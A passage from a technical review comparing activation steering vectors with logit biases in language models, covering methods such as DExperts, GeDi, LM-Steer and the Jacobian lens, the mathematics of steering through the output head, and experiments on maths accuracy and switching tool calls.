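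TokenBias and LogitTilt both use log-probabilities from the tested model, so the gap between their results suggests that a bias that changes with the conversation can be much more effective than a fixed one. But the two methods also use different prompts, which may explain some of the gap. TokenBias asks for a list of words, while LogitTilt tells the model to play a character who shows the behaviour. That instruction was very effective by itself, scoring 99.0 percent when Skapars and Manino sampled only from the predictions made with it.

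Combining the two predictions mainly made the text more natural. To measure this, Skapars and Manino calculated the probability that the unsteered model gave to each token of the replies, and took the geometric mean. It was 37.1 percent for LogitTilt and 13.4 percent with the instruction alone. TokenBias scored 24.8 percent, slightly below the 27.5 percent for replies without steering. One TokenBias reply used the word "hollow" twice in the same phrase, which is a risk with a fixed bias because it still favours a word just after the model has used it.

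### Biases from extra models

GeDi and DExperts also recompute the bias at each step, but they get it from separately trained models. DExperts, by Alisa Liu and colleagues, uses an "expert" trained on text with the desired quality and an "anti-expert" trained on text with the opposite quality. Both read the text so far and produce logits for the next token. The method adds the difference to the main model's logits:

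logits = z + α · (z_expert − z_anti-expert)

GeDi, by Ben Krause and colleagues, uses one extra model that predicts text under either of two labels, such as "polite" and "impolite". For each possible next token, it compares how probable the resulting text would be under each label, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the text belongs to the desired class. If the two labels are equally likely beforehand and the text is four times as probable under "polite", the probability that it is polite is 80 percent. GeDi uses these probabilities to reweight the main model's predictions and filter out poor candidates.

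These methods can treat the same word differently in different sentences. A fixed bias towards positive words would lower the probability of "bad" everywhere, even after "not", where an expert trained on positive reviews could raise it. However, these methods require training extra models and running them for every token.

Hu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation*, make the second model by fine-tuning the first with an adapter for one pass through a task's training data. They then compare the tuned model's predictions with the original's at every decoding step. They call the method Steering Vector Decoding, but its "steering vector" changes the logits, not the hidden state.

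Let p₀ be the original model's probabilities and p₁ the tuned model's. The method computes a change δ for each token and adds it, multiplied by a strength μ, to the tuned model's logits:

δ(v) = p₁(v) · [D − log(p₁(v) / p₀(v))]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is the average of log(p₁/p₀) weighted by p₁. The factor p₁(v) keeps the change small for unlikely tokens. Hu and colleagues choose the strength μ in advance. For each token in a set of correct answers, they estimate the strength that would most improve the prediction, then average these estimates.

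The aim is to push the tuned model further in the direction that tuning has already moved it. The published formula appears to have the wrong sign for this. If tuning raises the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.7 and lowers "no" from 0.5 to 0.3, δ is about −0.18 for "yes" and +0.18 for "no", so a positive μ would undo some of the tuning.

Hu and colleagues also argue that their edit is equivalent, to a first approximation, to a step of fine-tuning. But they prove only that a small change to the logits changes the training loss in proportion to the slope of the loss in that direction. This is true of any small change to the logits, so it gives no special reason to expect their edit to resemble fine-tuning.

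The method also bans every token less than a tenth as probable as the most probable one. Without the ban, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers judged truthful fell from 55.5 percent to almost zero, and the model answered one question with only a string of repeated symbols.

With the ban in place, the gains were mostly small. On eight tests of commonsense reasoning, average accuracy rose from 75.5 to 77.1 percent for Qwen2.5-7B with a low-rank adapter and from 85.5 to 86.1 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, were less consistent. Llama 3.1 8B improved by almost 5 points on average with a low-rank adapter. But on questions with only one correct answer, its accuracy fell by 4 to 7 points with the three other kinds of adapter that Hu and colleagues tried.

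### A bias from changed output embeddings

A bias can also depend on the context without a second model. In *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the bias comes from a change to the output head. The method, LM-Steer, replaces each token's row in the output head, called its output embedding e_v, with:

e'_v = e_v + ε · W e_v

W is a learned square matrix, the same for every token, and ε sets the strength. If c is the context vector, meaning the normalised hidden state after the last layer, the new logit is:

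c · e'_v = c · e_v + ε · (c · W e_v)

The last term, the logit bias, contains c, so it changes with the text. For example, suppose embeddings have two numbers, a token's embedding is (0, 1), and W turns it into (1, 0). The token's bias is +ε if the context vector is (1, 0) and −ε if it is (−1, 0). Adding the same vector to c in every context would instead give each token a fixed bias.

Han and colleagues learn W by training the model to predict texts with the desired quality when ε is positive and texts with the opposite quality when ε is negative. The model's own weights stay the same. For GPT-2 Large, W has about 1.6 million numbers, or 0.2 percent of the model's size. A user can then adjust ε without more training. In one series of tests, raising ε to eight times its starting value reduced a toxicity score from 0.54 to 0.31, while perplexity rose from 24 to 31.

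Han and colleagues also trained a fixed bias, with one learned number for each token, so their results are especially useful for judging how much context matters. (Such a bias could be trained on rewards instead of example texts, as some steering vectors are.) To test toxicity, they generated 25 short continuations of each of 10,000 harmless prompts and averaged the toxicity of the most toxic one for each prompt. To test sentiment, they used prompts that unsteered GPT-2 always continued negatively and measured how often each method produced a positive continuation.

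| Method | Toxicity of worst continuation | Perplexity, toxicity test | Positive continuations | Perplexity, sentiment test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no steering | 0.527 | 25.5 | 0.0% | 29.3 |
| Learned fixed bias | 0.270 | 18.3 | 25.6% | 99.5 |
| LM-Steer | 0.249 | 28.3 | 41.2% | 41.2 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 32.4 | 36.4% | 45.8 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 60.0 | 26.8% | 58.4 |

The unsteered results come from the smallest GPT-2 model and the others from larger ones, so small differences from the first row mean little.

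The fixed bias reduced toxicity almost as much as LM-Steer and more than DExperts, and it had the lowest perplexity of any method. DExperts did slightly better than the fixed bias on a second measure, the chance that at least one continuation was toxic, which was 8.9 percent for LM-Steer, 12.8 percent for DExperts and 15.4 percent for the fixed bias. Toxicity in short texts depends heavily on particular words, which may explain why a fixed bias was nearly enough.

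The fixed bias did much worse on sentiment. It produced fewer positive continuations than LM-Steer or DExperts, and its perplexity of almost 100 suggests that it badly degraded the text. Turning a negative opening into a positive sentence probably requires different words in different contexts. The fixed bias was also the weakest of the four methods at continuing positive prompts negatively. In that test, 73.7 percent of its continuations remained positive, compared with 54.8 percent for LM-Steer and 36.0 percent for DExperts.

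The toxicity scores may overstate the difference a reader would notice. Four student annotators compared 50 continuations from LM-Steer with 50 from unsteered GPT-2. They judged LM-Steer's continuation less toxic in 24.5 percent of comparisons and GPT-2's less toxic in 19.0 percent, and called the rest a tie. Most continuations of harmless prompts aren't toxic even without steering, but the automatic score counts only the most toxic of 25 continuations.

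## Mathematical analysis of a direction passed through the output head

Adding a steering vector after the model's final normalisation has exactly the same effect as adding a fixed bias to the logits. If the vector is added at any earlier point, its effect on the logits also depends on the text, so a fixed bias can only approximate it. The accuracy of that approximation depends on where the vector is added and how strong it is.

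### After the final normalisation

Let h be the last hidden state after normalisation. The logits are W_U · h, and adding a steering vector gives:

W_U · (h + α · v) = W_U · h + α · W_U · v

The last term doesn't contain h, so it is the same at every decoding step. For each token, it equals α times the dot product of the token's output row and v. It raises the logits of tokens whose rows point in the same direction as v and lowers the logits of tokens whose rows point the opposite way.

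Suppose a model has hidden states of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens. The hidden state is (2, 1), and an engineer adds v = (−1, 1) with α = 1:

| Token | Output row | Logit before | Bias | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 0) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% |
| no | (0, 1) | 1 | +1 | 2 | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| maybe | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.0% | 9.0% |

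The odds between two tokens are multiplied by e raised to the difference between their biases. Here the difference is 2, so the odds of "no" over "yes" rise about 7.4-fold, from 0.37 to 2.7. The factor would be the same for any other hidden state. A developer with access only to the logits would get the same result by setting a bias of −1 for "yes" and +1 for "no".

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a similar rule for concepts. It assumes that hidden states are weighted sums of nearly perpendicular concept directions, and that the model computes a concept's probability from the weight on its direction. Adding m times that direction to the hidden state then adds a · m to the logarithm of the concept's odds, where a is a constant. In Bayes' rule, the logarithms of the prior odds and of the evidence also add. Under these assumptions,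 steering therefore resembles changing the model's prior belief, which multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the text contains.

If v is a difference of means, its logit bias has a simple interpretation. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every token in that context. Subtracting the average hidden state on negative texts from the average on positive texts therefore gives each token, up to a shared constant:

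bias = average log-probability after positive texts − average log-probability after negative texts

This resembles the scores that SWAI computes from word counts, except that it uses the model's predictions instead of the words in the texts.

### How the effect changes with steering strength

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyse this case theoretically, using a simplified model that has an output head but no normalisation and has learned its training data perfectly. Each concept is a separate set of tokens. As the steering strength α rises from very negative to very positive, the tokens with the highest bias become steadily more probable and those with the lowest bias steadily less probable. Every other token's probability rises to a peak and then falls.

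The slope of a token's log-probability explains these peaks:

slope = the token's bias − the average bias of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities

Steering moves probability towards tokens with a high bias, so the probability-weighted average bias rises with α and exceeds the bias of one token after another. A token's probability falls once the average exceeds its bias. In the example, "maybe" has a bias of 0 and the average starts at −0.42. The probability of "maybe" rises from 9.0 percent to 10.0 percent at α = 0.5, where the average reaches 0, then falls to 1.8 percent at α = 3.

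Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that the probabilities of target-concept tokens peak at a higher α than those of other tokens. So there can be a range of strengths at which the target concept is prominent but the model still has a choice of words. The total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve.

They measure the cost of steering by cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the token that actually comes next. For small α:

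increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ · α² · average variance of the biases

The variance is taken over the model's next-token distribution in each context. A perfectly trained model is already at its lowest cross-entropy, so the increase from steering has no term proportional to α. Weak steering therefore raises cross-entropy only slightly, and doubling the strength makes the increase about four times as large. In the example, where the variance is 0.73, the increase is about 0.004 at α = 0.1 and 0.015 at α = 0.2.

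Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always degrades overall performance. This is true of predicting ordinary text, but some of the increase in loss is intended, because a steered model is supposed to write differently from its training data. The same formula applies to a logit bias with the same values.

### The effect of normalisation

Engineers usually add steering vectors before the final normalisation. In Llama models, this step divides the hidden state by its root mean square, σ. It also multiplies each entry by a learned number, but those numbers can be absorbed into the output head. If σ₀ is the root mean square before steering and σ₁ is the value afterwards, then:

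new logits = (σ₀/σ₁) · old logits + (α/σ₁) · W_U · v

The added bias now depends on σ₁, so the same vector has a stronger effect on a short hidden state than on a long one. The old logits are also multiplied by σ₀/σ₁. When steering lengthens the hidden state, this factor is below 1 and shrinks the differences between the old logits, much as a higher sampling temperature would.

Suppose (2, 1) is the hidden state before normalisation. Its root mean square is 1.58. Adding v gives (1, 2), which has the same root mean square, so the biases shrink from −1 and +1 to −0.63 and +0.63. The odds of "no" over "yes" rise 3.5-fold instead of 7.4-fold. At higher strengths, the difference is much larger:

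| α | "yes", vector before normalisation | "no", vector before normalisation | "maybe", vector before normalisation | "no", same vector after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.1% | 29.3% | 15.6% | 29.3% |
| 1 | 29.3% | 55.1% | 15.6% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 16.4% | 67.3% | 16.4% | 90.4% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 69.8% | 19.7% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 68.6% | 21.9% | over 99.9% |
| Limit | 9.0% | 66.5% | 24.5% | 100% |

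When the vector is added before normalisation, the probability of "no" peaks at about 70 percent as α increases, then falls slightly. For large α, σ₁ grows in proportion to α, so the original logits shrink towards zero and the bias approaches W_U · v divided by the root mean square of v. A logit bias can grow without limit, so it can make any token almost certain.

A token's logit has a ceiling because every normalised hidden state has the same length, which is the square root of its number of entries. That length is 64 for Llama 3.1 8B, so no steering vector can raise a token's logit above 64 times the length of the token's output row.

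Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that a similar limit applies to a vector added at any layer. Each later layer normalises its input, so the amount it adds to the residual stream stays bounded however large α becomes. As α grows, α · v outweighs everything else in the stream, and the logits approach W_U · Norm(v) for every prompt. Passing a middle-layer vector directly through the output head therefore gives the right logits at extreme strengths, where the prompt no longer affects them, but at useful strengths the later layers also affect the logits.

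Experiments on eleven language models, mostly steering a middle layer, tested these predictions. As predicted, the probabilities of most tracked tokens rose and then fell as the steering strength α increased, while a few tokens dominated at high strengths. At α = 200, the most probable tokens for the concept "joy" included "happiness" and "laughter". Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text formed a U shape around α = 0 and levelled off at large strengths.

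The frequency of the concept in the models' replies mostly followed an S-shaped curve, but in some cases it departed from the curve because a punctuation mark became the most probable token and the text degenerated. At the final layer, the tokens that dominated at high strengths were generally those with the most extreme log-odds, as the theory predicts, but this did not hold at intermediate layers. The simplified model therefore seems to predict the overall shape of the effects well, but to be less reliable at predicting which words a middle-layer vector makes more likely.

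### Biases that no direction can produce

Adding a vector after normalisation has the same effect as adding a logit bias, but most logit biases can't be produced this way. Steering vectors for Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 numbers, so the biases they can produce span at most 4,096 of the roughly 128,000 dimensions in the space of logit biases, or about 3 percent.

The three-token example is too small to show this restriction, because only differences between logits matter and the steering vector's two components are enough to set them. Suppose the vocabulary also contains "never", with the output row (0, 0.9). Every steering vector then gives "never" 0.9 times the bias it gives "no". Lowering "no" by 10 therefore also lowers "never" by 9, whereas a logit bias can ban "no" and leave "never" unchanged.

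This makes a direction a poor way to ban one particular word. The restriction may help with a style or topic, because the direction also affects tokens with similar output rows, including some a developer might not have thought to list.

### Directions from earlier layers

A vector added at a middle layer passes through more attention and feedforward parts before it reaches the output head. For a small vector, the Jacobian, J, describes the result. This is a matrix that gives the change in each entry of the final hidden state per unit of change in each entry of the earlier one. If σ stays about the same, then:

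change in logits ≈ (α/σ) · W_U · J · v

J depends on the text, so this is not a fixed bias. Suppose a later layer adds the first number of the hidden state to the second if the first is positive. An engineer adds v = (1, 0) before this layer. The output rows for "yes" and "no" are the same as before, and normalisation is omitted for simplicity.

- If the hidden state is (2, 1), the vector raises the first number by 1, and the later layer raises the second by 1 as well. Both "yes" and "no" gain 1, so the odds between them don't change.
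- If the hidden state is (−2, 1), the first number stays negative and the later layer adds nothing. Only "yes" gains 1, so its odds over "no" rise 2.7-fold.

No fixed bias can match the results in both contexts. If the contexts are equally common, the average bias is +1 for "yes" and +0.5 for "no", which is wrong in both.

### Averaging over contexts

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of average to interpret the activations of Anthropic's Claude models. Its method, the Jacobian lens, computes one matrix for each layer by averaging the Jacobian over 1,000 prompts. The average covers the effect of every position in the text on itself and on all later positions. The method averages over prompts because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how that prompt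 uses a concept.

To read a hidden state, the lens multiplies it by the averaged Jacobian, normalises the product and passes it through the output head. This gives a list of words that the hidden state tends to make the model say, now or later. The older logit lens skips the Jacobian, in effect assuming that later layers leave the hidden state unchanged. Replacing J with its average in the formula for the change in logits also gives an approximate fixed bias for a steering vector.

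Each of the two lenses assigns a direction to every token. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a token's two directions were nearly perpendicular in the first third of the layers, then became more similar, and almost coincided in the last few. Passing a steering vector straight through the output head, without the Jacobian, should therefore work well near the end of the network and badly near the start.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) uses the averaged Jacobian to predict the side effects of steering. When a model is steered towards one word, the paper's formula estimates the change in every other word's logit from the product of the two words' lens directions. Words with directions similar to the target's should therefore also see their logits rise.

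The formula strictly applies only to small changes, but Murphy and Brostow steer with vectors as long as a typical hidden state. They compare predicted and measured changes by rank correlation, which depends only on their order. An approximation could score well by correctly predicting which words gain most, even if it is wrong about how much they gain.

A vector's average effect on the output can hide when that effect occurs, as an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report any it detected. They added the Jacobian-lens vector for "lightning" to the activations during the user's message. Claude named lightning when it reported the thought, but the vector didn't make it say the word earlier in its reply. A fixed logit bias towards "lightning" would have raised the word's probability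 at every step.

The Jacobian lens was also worse than the logit lens at predicting Claude's next token through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues designed it to find concepts the model is using, including ones it isn't about to output, so they don't consider this a defect. On multi-step reasoning questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for an intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's direction.

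The method may work less well on small models. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, reports that the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

Even a Jacobian computed for the exact prompt becomes less accurate as the steering strength α increases, because it omits terms in α² and higher powers. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) attributes this curvature mainly to the layers after the steering point, not to the chosen behaviour. A logit bias can therefore approximate one vector better than another of the same strength, depending on where the engineer adds each one.

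### When context matters

The later layers can turn a fixed vector into an effect that suits the context. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied how much this matters by training steering vectors to imitate models that had gone through reinforcement learning. On most tasks, one fixed vector at each steered layer gave the original model more than 85 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning. When they steered only one layer, fixed vectors worked well in the lower and middle layers but less well near the output.

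Cai and colleagues suggest that the cause was too few remaining layers to make the vector's effect depend on context. Weak training signals didn't seem to be responsible, since the gradients were about as large near the output as in the early layers. To test their explanation, they kept one direction per layer but let its strength vary with the hidden state. This improved performance at all four late layers they tried. A control with as many trainable parameters but a constant strength didn't produce the same improvement.

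Near the output, most of the learned strengths were close to either 0 or 1, so the direction was apparently useful for some tokens and best switched off for others. A fixed logit bias can't be switched on and off in this way. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) also reports that last-layer vectors differ in kind from earlier ones, a difference that can be examined more directly through experiments inside the network.

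### The best possible logit bias

Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, ask how much a fixed bias can achieve, whether or not it comes from a steering vector. They assume a reward r for each complete reply, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The aim is a high average reward without moving too far from the original model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A number τ sets the penalty on this divergence.

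The best solution multiplies the original probability of every complete reply by exp(r/τ), then rescales the results to add up to one. A model can produce exactly these probabilities one token at a time by using:

ideal logits = original logits + log Z(text so far, next token)

Z is the average of exp(r/τ) over all the ways the original model might finish the reply after that token. The ideal solution is therefore a logit bias that can change at every step.

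A fixed bias δ is ideal only if, for every prompt and every possible text so far:

log Z(text so far, next token) = δ(next token) + c(text so far)

The number c can vary with the text because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the token probabilities. But the differences between tokens must be the same for every text. Cohen and colleagues call this condition factorisation.

A fixed bias fails when different questions need different answers. Suppose a model must say whether a number is prime. For the number 7, starting with "yes" leads to a reward 80 percent of the time and starting with "no" does so 20 percent of the time. With τ = 1, the ideal bias favours "yes" by 0.57. For the number 8, the percentages are reversed, so the ideal bias favours "no" by 0.57. If both questions are equally common, the best fixed bias between the two words is zero. By contrast, the ideal penalty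 for a token that starts an irrelevant digression might be similar in almost any context.

### Estimating a fixed bias from samples

Cohen and colleagues estimate the bias without access to the model's weights or hidden states. The model writes many replies, and each reply receives a reward. The software then picks random positions in the replies and records which token the model chose there and the probability p it gave that token. With n sampled positions in total, the estimate for a token is:

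Ẑ(token) = (1/n) · Σ exp(r/τ) / p

The sum covers only the positions where the token appeared. Dividing by p corrects for the model choosing some tokens more often than others. On average, Ẑ equals the value obtained by inserting the token at a random position and letting the model finish the reply.

The bias is log(Ẑ + ε), where ε is a small constant, minus the average of this logarithm over the vocabulary. The constant is needed for the same reason as in SWAI's formula, and it also makes the estimates for rare tokens less extreme. In the accuracy experiments, exp(r/τ) was 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one. A token in a correct reply therefore added 2 to the sum if its probability was 50 percent and 100 if it was 1 percent, so a few chance appearances in correct replies can give a rare token a misleadingly high estimate.

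### A guarantee, and how strict it is

Factorisation rarely holds exactly, so Cohen and colleagues also derive a guarantee for when it holds approximately. Let ε be the largest distance between the fixed bias and the ideal one at any point in the text, after choosing the best constant c. The distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences over the whole vocabulary. If rewards range from 0 to R and replies have T tokens, then:

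gain in average reward ≥ (V/R) · (1 − exp(−R/τ)) − R · ε · √(T/8)

V is the variance of the reward among the original model's replies to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The first term is a lower bound on the gain from the ideal bias, and the second is an upper bound on the loss from using a fixed bias. If the model always succeeds on some prompts and always fails on the others, V is zero and the formula guarantees no gain.

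For a reward of 0 or 1, R is 1 and V is at most 0.25. With T = 2,048 tokens, √(T/8) is 16. The formula can guarantee a gain only if 16ε is less than 0.25, so ε must be below about 0.016. With τ = 1, the limit falls to about 0.010.

This condition is very strict because it applies to all 128,000 or so tokens together, at every point the ideal model could reach. In the example about prime numbers, a bias of zero is off by 0.28 each for "yes" and "no" in each context, so ε is about 0.40, which is 40 times the limit for τ = 1. A fixed bias may still help when the condition fails, because the formula covers the worst case, but the guarantee seems unlikely to apply to most practical tasks.

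The proof doesn't cover Cohen and colleagues' own accuracy experiments either. They set the reward to 0 for a correct answer and minus infinity for a wrong one, so that exp(r/τ) equals 1 or 0, but minus infinity is outside the range the proof allows.

### What a learned fixed bias achieved

Cohen and colleagues learned a bias of about 128,000 numbers for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on 5,000 competition problems from MATH rose from 30.3 to 33.1 percent, each with a margin of error of about 1.3 points. The gain was less clear on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

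On a 45-question GPQA test of graduate-level science, the number of correct answers rose from 10 (22.2 percent) to 13 (28.9 percent) with the bias. The margin of error was 13 percentage points, too wide to show whether the bias helped. With low-rank adapters trained by reinforcement learning, the model answered 14 questions correctly.

The learned bias seems to have worked mainly by keeping replies on the original problem. Among the tokens that appeared in the steered model's replies to maths problems, it made 137 more likely and 5,602 less likely. Two of the tokens it promoted most were the end-of-text marker and " Problem", both of which made the software end the reply. It discouraged words such as " Question" and " Lesson", which often came before the model started a new exercise or a tutorial. Llama's scores without the bias were also low for this model, which suggests that scores with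 plain prompts could improve without the model getting better at mathematics.

A separate experiment tried to shorten replies to MATH problems while preserving accuracy. These are the average lengths in tokens:

| Model | Original | Fixed logit bias | Low-rank adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 941 | 864 | 466 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 316 | 299 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,018 | 1,018 | 276 |

The fixed bias shortened Llama's replies by 8 percent, while the adapters halved them. Qwen's original replies were close to the limit of 1,024 tokens, so the software probably truncated most of them, which could hide a small effect of the bias. The adapters reduced Gemma's replies to about six tokens, too few to show any working.

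Cohen and colleagues also used different training rewards for the two methods. They rewarded the adapters for short replies only when the answer was correct, but trained the logit bias on length alone and then chose settings that kept accuracy close to the original.

Even so, many of the changes to Llama's word choices were sensible ways to shorten its answers. The bias made a single line break more likely and a double one less likely, and it favoured "Use" over "Using", which tends to begin a longer explanation. It also made " Check" less likely, so some of the text it removed may have been the model verifying its answers.

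## Experiments inside the network: does steering do more than raise word scores?

A steering vector added at the last layer acts almost like a logit bias. If the vector is added earlier, the later layers might give it effects that no logit bias can match, or they might just convert it into a boost for a few words. To find out which happens, researchers have replaced a vector with the word it promotes, removed the part of it that points towards that word, and blocked its routes to the output.

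### A vector that supplies the first word

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues returned to steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning, but trained only one vector at a time to study each layer separately. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers, and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, and averaged accuracy over six maths benchmarks.

In the Qwen model, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the original model and full training. When the researchers passed this vector through the output head, it best matched the token "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. Across 1,000 problems, the vector also increased the model's prediction of "To" more than that of any other token, mostly at the first token of the reply.

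They then replaced the vector with the word "To" at the end of each prompt. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75 percent of the gain from the vector. "To" often begins a phrase like "To solve this problem", so it probably leads the model into a worked solution. A logit bias at the first decoding step could do the same. The remaining quarter of the gain may come from the vector's effect on later tokens, which this test didn't isolate.

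The result for Llama was similar but weaker. The last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap, and its cosine similarity with any single token was at most 0.12. The vector mainly promoted "Step" at the start of the reply. Adding "Step" to the prompt also improved accuracy, and at temperature zero it worked better than the vector. The researchers suggest that the vector did worse because it stays active throughout the reply and disturbs later words. A fixed logit bias would have the same problem.

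Vectors at earlier layers worked differently. For each one, the researchers measured the average change it caused in Qwen's final hidden state. These changes had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with one another, but only about 0.21 with the last-layer vector. Training at the last layer could have found the same average change, since a vector there can point in any direction, but it produced a different one and reached lower accuracy than training at most earlier layers. The average change is therefore probably not enough to explain why the earlier vectors work, unless last-layer training failed to find it.

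### What one more layer adds

A vector at the second-to-last layer improved Qwen's accuracy more than the last-layer vector did, although only one layer remained to process it. The researchers added the same vector at different points to see whether that layer's attention part or its feedforward part mattered more:

- When they added it after the whole layer, the gain fell to about that of the last-layer vector.
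- When they added it between the two parts, so that it skipped attention, more than half of the gain remained in Qwen and about 70 percent in Llama.
- When they trained a new vector for the position between the two parts, it matched the original in both models.

The feedforward part therefore seems to be enough for a vector to have effects that a last-layer bias doesn't. In Qwen, the second-to-last vector still promoted "To", but it also affected later parts of the reply. In one example it made "calculations" more likely where the model would have written "solution", which may keep the model from ending its reasoning too early. It also made line breaks and the symbols that start a code comment more likely.

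### Switching a tool call

Many chatbots can call external tools, such as a weather service or a calendar, by writing the tool's name and inputs. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tested whether steering could make a model call a different tool from the one a user's request needed.

The researchers gave each model a list of 15 tools and wrote three requests for each tool. They averaged the hidden states at the last token of the prompt over two of the requests and kept the third for testing. The steering vector from one tool to another was the difference between their averages. They added it once, at the last token of the prompt, with a strength of 0.7. The prompt ended with the opening of a tool call, so the model's next token would begin the tool's name.

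With 15 tools, there are 210 ways to switch from one to another. In eight chat models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, last-layer steering produced the full name of the chosen tool in 56 to 78 percent of these cases, compared with at most 1 percent without steering. In the three models that Wu and colleagues studied most closely, testing with a different request changed the rate by up to 19 percentage points.

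Much of the remaining failure came from four tools whose names begin with the same token, "get": get_weather, get_news, get_stock_price and get_directions. A single edit at the last layer changes only the scores for the next token. If the user asks about the weather and the vector points to get_news, the vector promotes "get", which the model would have written anyway. The model then completes the name as get_weather, based on the unedited prompt.

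This limits how many pairs last-layer steering can switch. Eleven tools have a unique first token, and steering can switch to each of them from any of the 14 other tools, which makes 154 pairs. Steering can also switch from each of those eleven to one "get" tool, the one the model produces after writing "get", which adds 11 pairs. Of these 165 pairs, steering switched 161 to 163 in the three strongest models. On a public benchmark of tool calls, last-layer steering likewise switched no calls between tools whose names shared a first word.

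### Steering compared with a real logit bias

Wu and colleagues also ran the direct comparison, adding a logit bias to the first token of the chosen tool's name. These are the numbers of pairs switched, out of 210:

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering at the last layer | 120 | 148 | 126 |
| Logit bias of 10 | 3 | 31 | 99 |
| Logit bias of 20 | 57 | 136 | 159 |
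| Forcing the first token | 137 | 165 | 159 |
| Steering at the best middle layer | 91 | 122 | 54 |

A bias of 20 multiplies a token's odds by almost 500 million, yet it switched only 57 pairs in Gemma, so the model must have given its original choices extremely high probability. Forcing the token, which is what a large enough bias does, switched more pairs than steering in all three models. At most one pair switched under last-layer steering but not under forcing.

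Forcing the tool's name can also change the rest of the call. After a successful switch, some models adapted the inputs to suit the new tool, but they did much the same when Wu and colleagues wrote the new name into the prompt without steering. For someone who only wants a particular tool call, editing at the output is simpler than steering and at least as effective.

### Removing the part that points to the word

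The same study has some of the clearest evidence that steering can work differently at earlier layers. For each pair of tools, Wu and colleagues subtracted the output-head row for the first token of one name from the row for the first token of the other. Adding this "output direction" at the last layer does little except raise one name's score over the other's. They compared it with the steering vector at eight depths, keeping the lengths equal. They also removed from the steering vector everything that lay along the output directions of any of the 15 tools, and rescaled the rest to the original length.

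| Model and layer | Steering vector | Steering vector, output directions removed | Output direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 20 | 91 | 91 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last layer | 120 | 1 | 136 |
| Qwen 3 4B, layer 24 | 122 | 112 | 49 |
| Qwen 3 4B, last layer | 148 | 2 | 165 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 54 | 52 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last layer | 126 | 0 | 159 |

At the last layer, removing the output directions left at most 2 switches out of 210. At the best middle layers, 92 to 100 percent of the switches remained, and the output direction alone did much worse than the steering vector. Random vectors of the same length switched at most 3 pairs at any layer.

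Wu and colleagues chose the middle layers using the same requests they tested on, which could exaggerate the difference. But when they kept those layers and tested on other requests, the steering vector still switched 36 to 108 pairs, compared with 0 to 33 for the target's output direction.

The middle-layer vector must also end up raising the score of the tool's name, because the call can't change otherwise. But the vector doesn't need to point towards the name when the engineer adds it. It seems to carry some information about which tool to use, which the later layers convert into a higher score for the name.

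To test this, Wu and colleagues built vectors with the original tool names, then replaced the names in the prompt with synonyms. If the vectors represented only the old names, they should not have helped the models produce the new ones. When applied at the middle layers, they led Gemma, Qwen and Llama to produce the new names in 44, 13 and 27 of 210 pairs, compared with 2, 1 and 4 for random vectors. At the last layer, they did little better than random vectors. Rebuilding the middle-layer vectors with the new names raised the counts to 126, 132 and 60, which suggests that much of the information in a tool's vector is tied to the tool's name.

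Wu and colleagues also tested whether models use these directions without steering. They took two requests that needed different tools and copied the difference between their hidden states into the run for the first request, which moved the logits towards the second tool. Copying only the part of the difference that lay along the steering vector produced 30 to 84 percent of the full effect across 29 layers in five models. They had selected layers where the full difference worked, but the result suggests that the steering vector captures part, but not all, of how models ordinarily choose a tool.

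Stronger steering at the middle layers can also switch between tools whose names share a first token. With a strength of 2, Gemma switched 188 of the 210 pairs, including many between "get" tools, while last-layer steering can switch at most 165. But Qwen and Llama almost never switched between "get" tools, and Wu and colleagues didn't test random vectors at this strength. A logit bias could also choose between these names if a developer applied it after "get". The middle-layer vector's practical advantage, where it works, is that a single edit can affect several later tokens.

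### Facts that middle-layer steering didn't change

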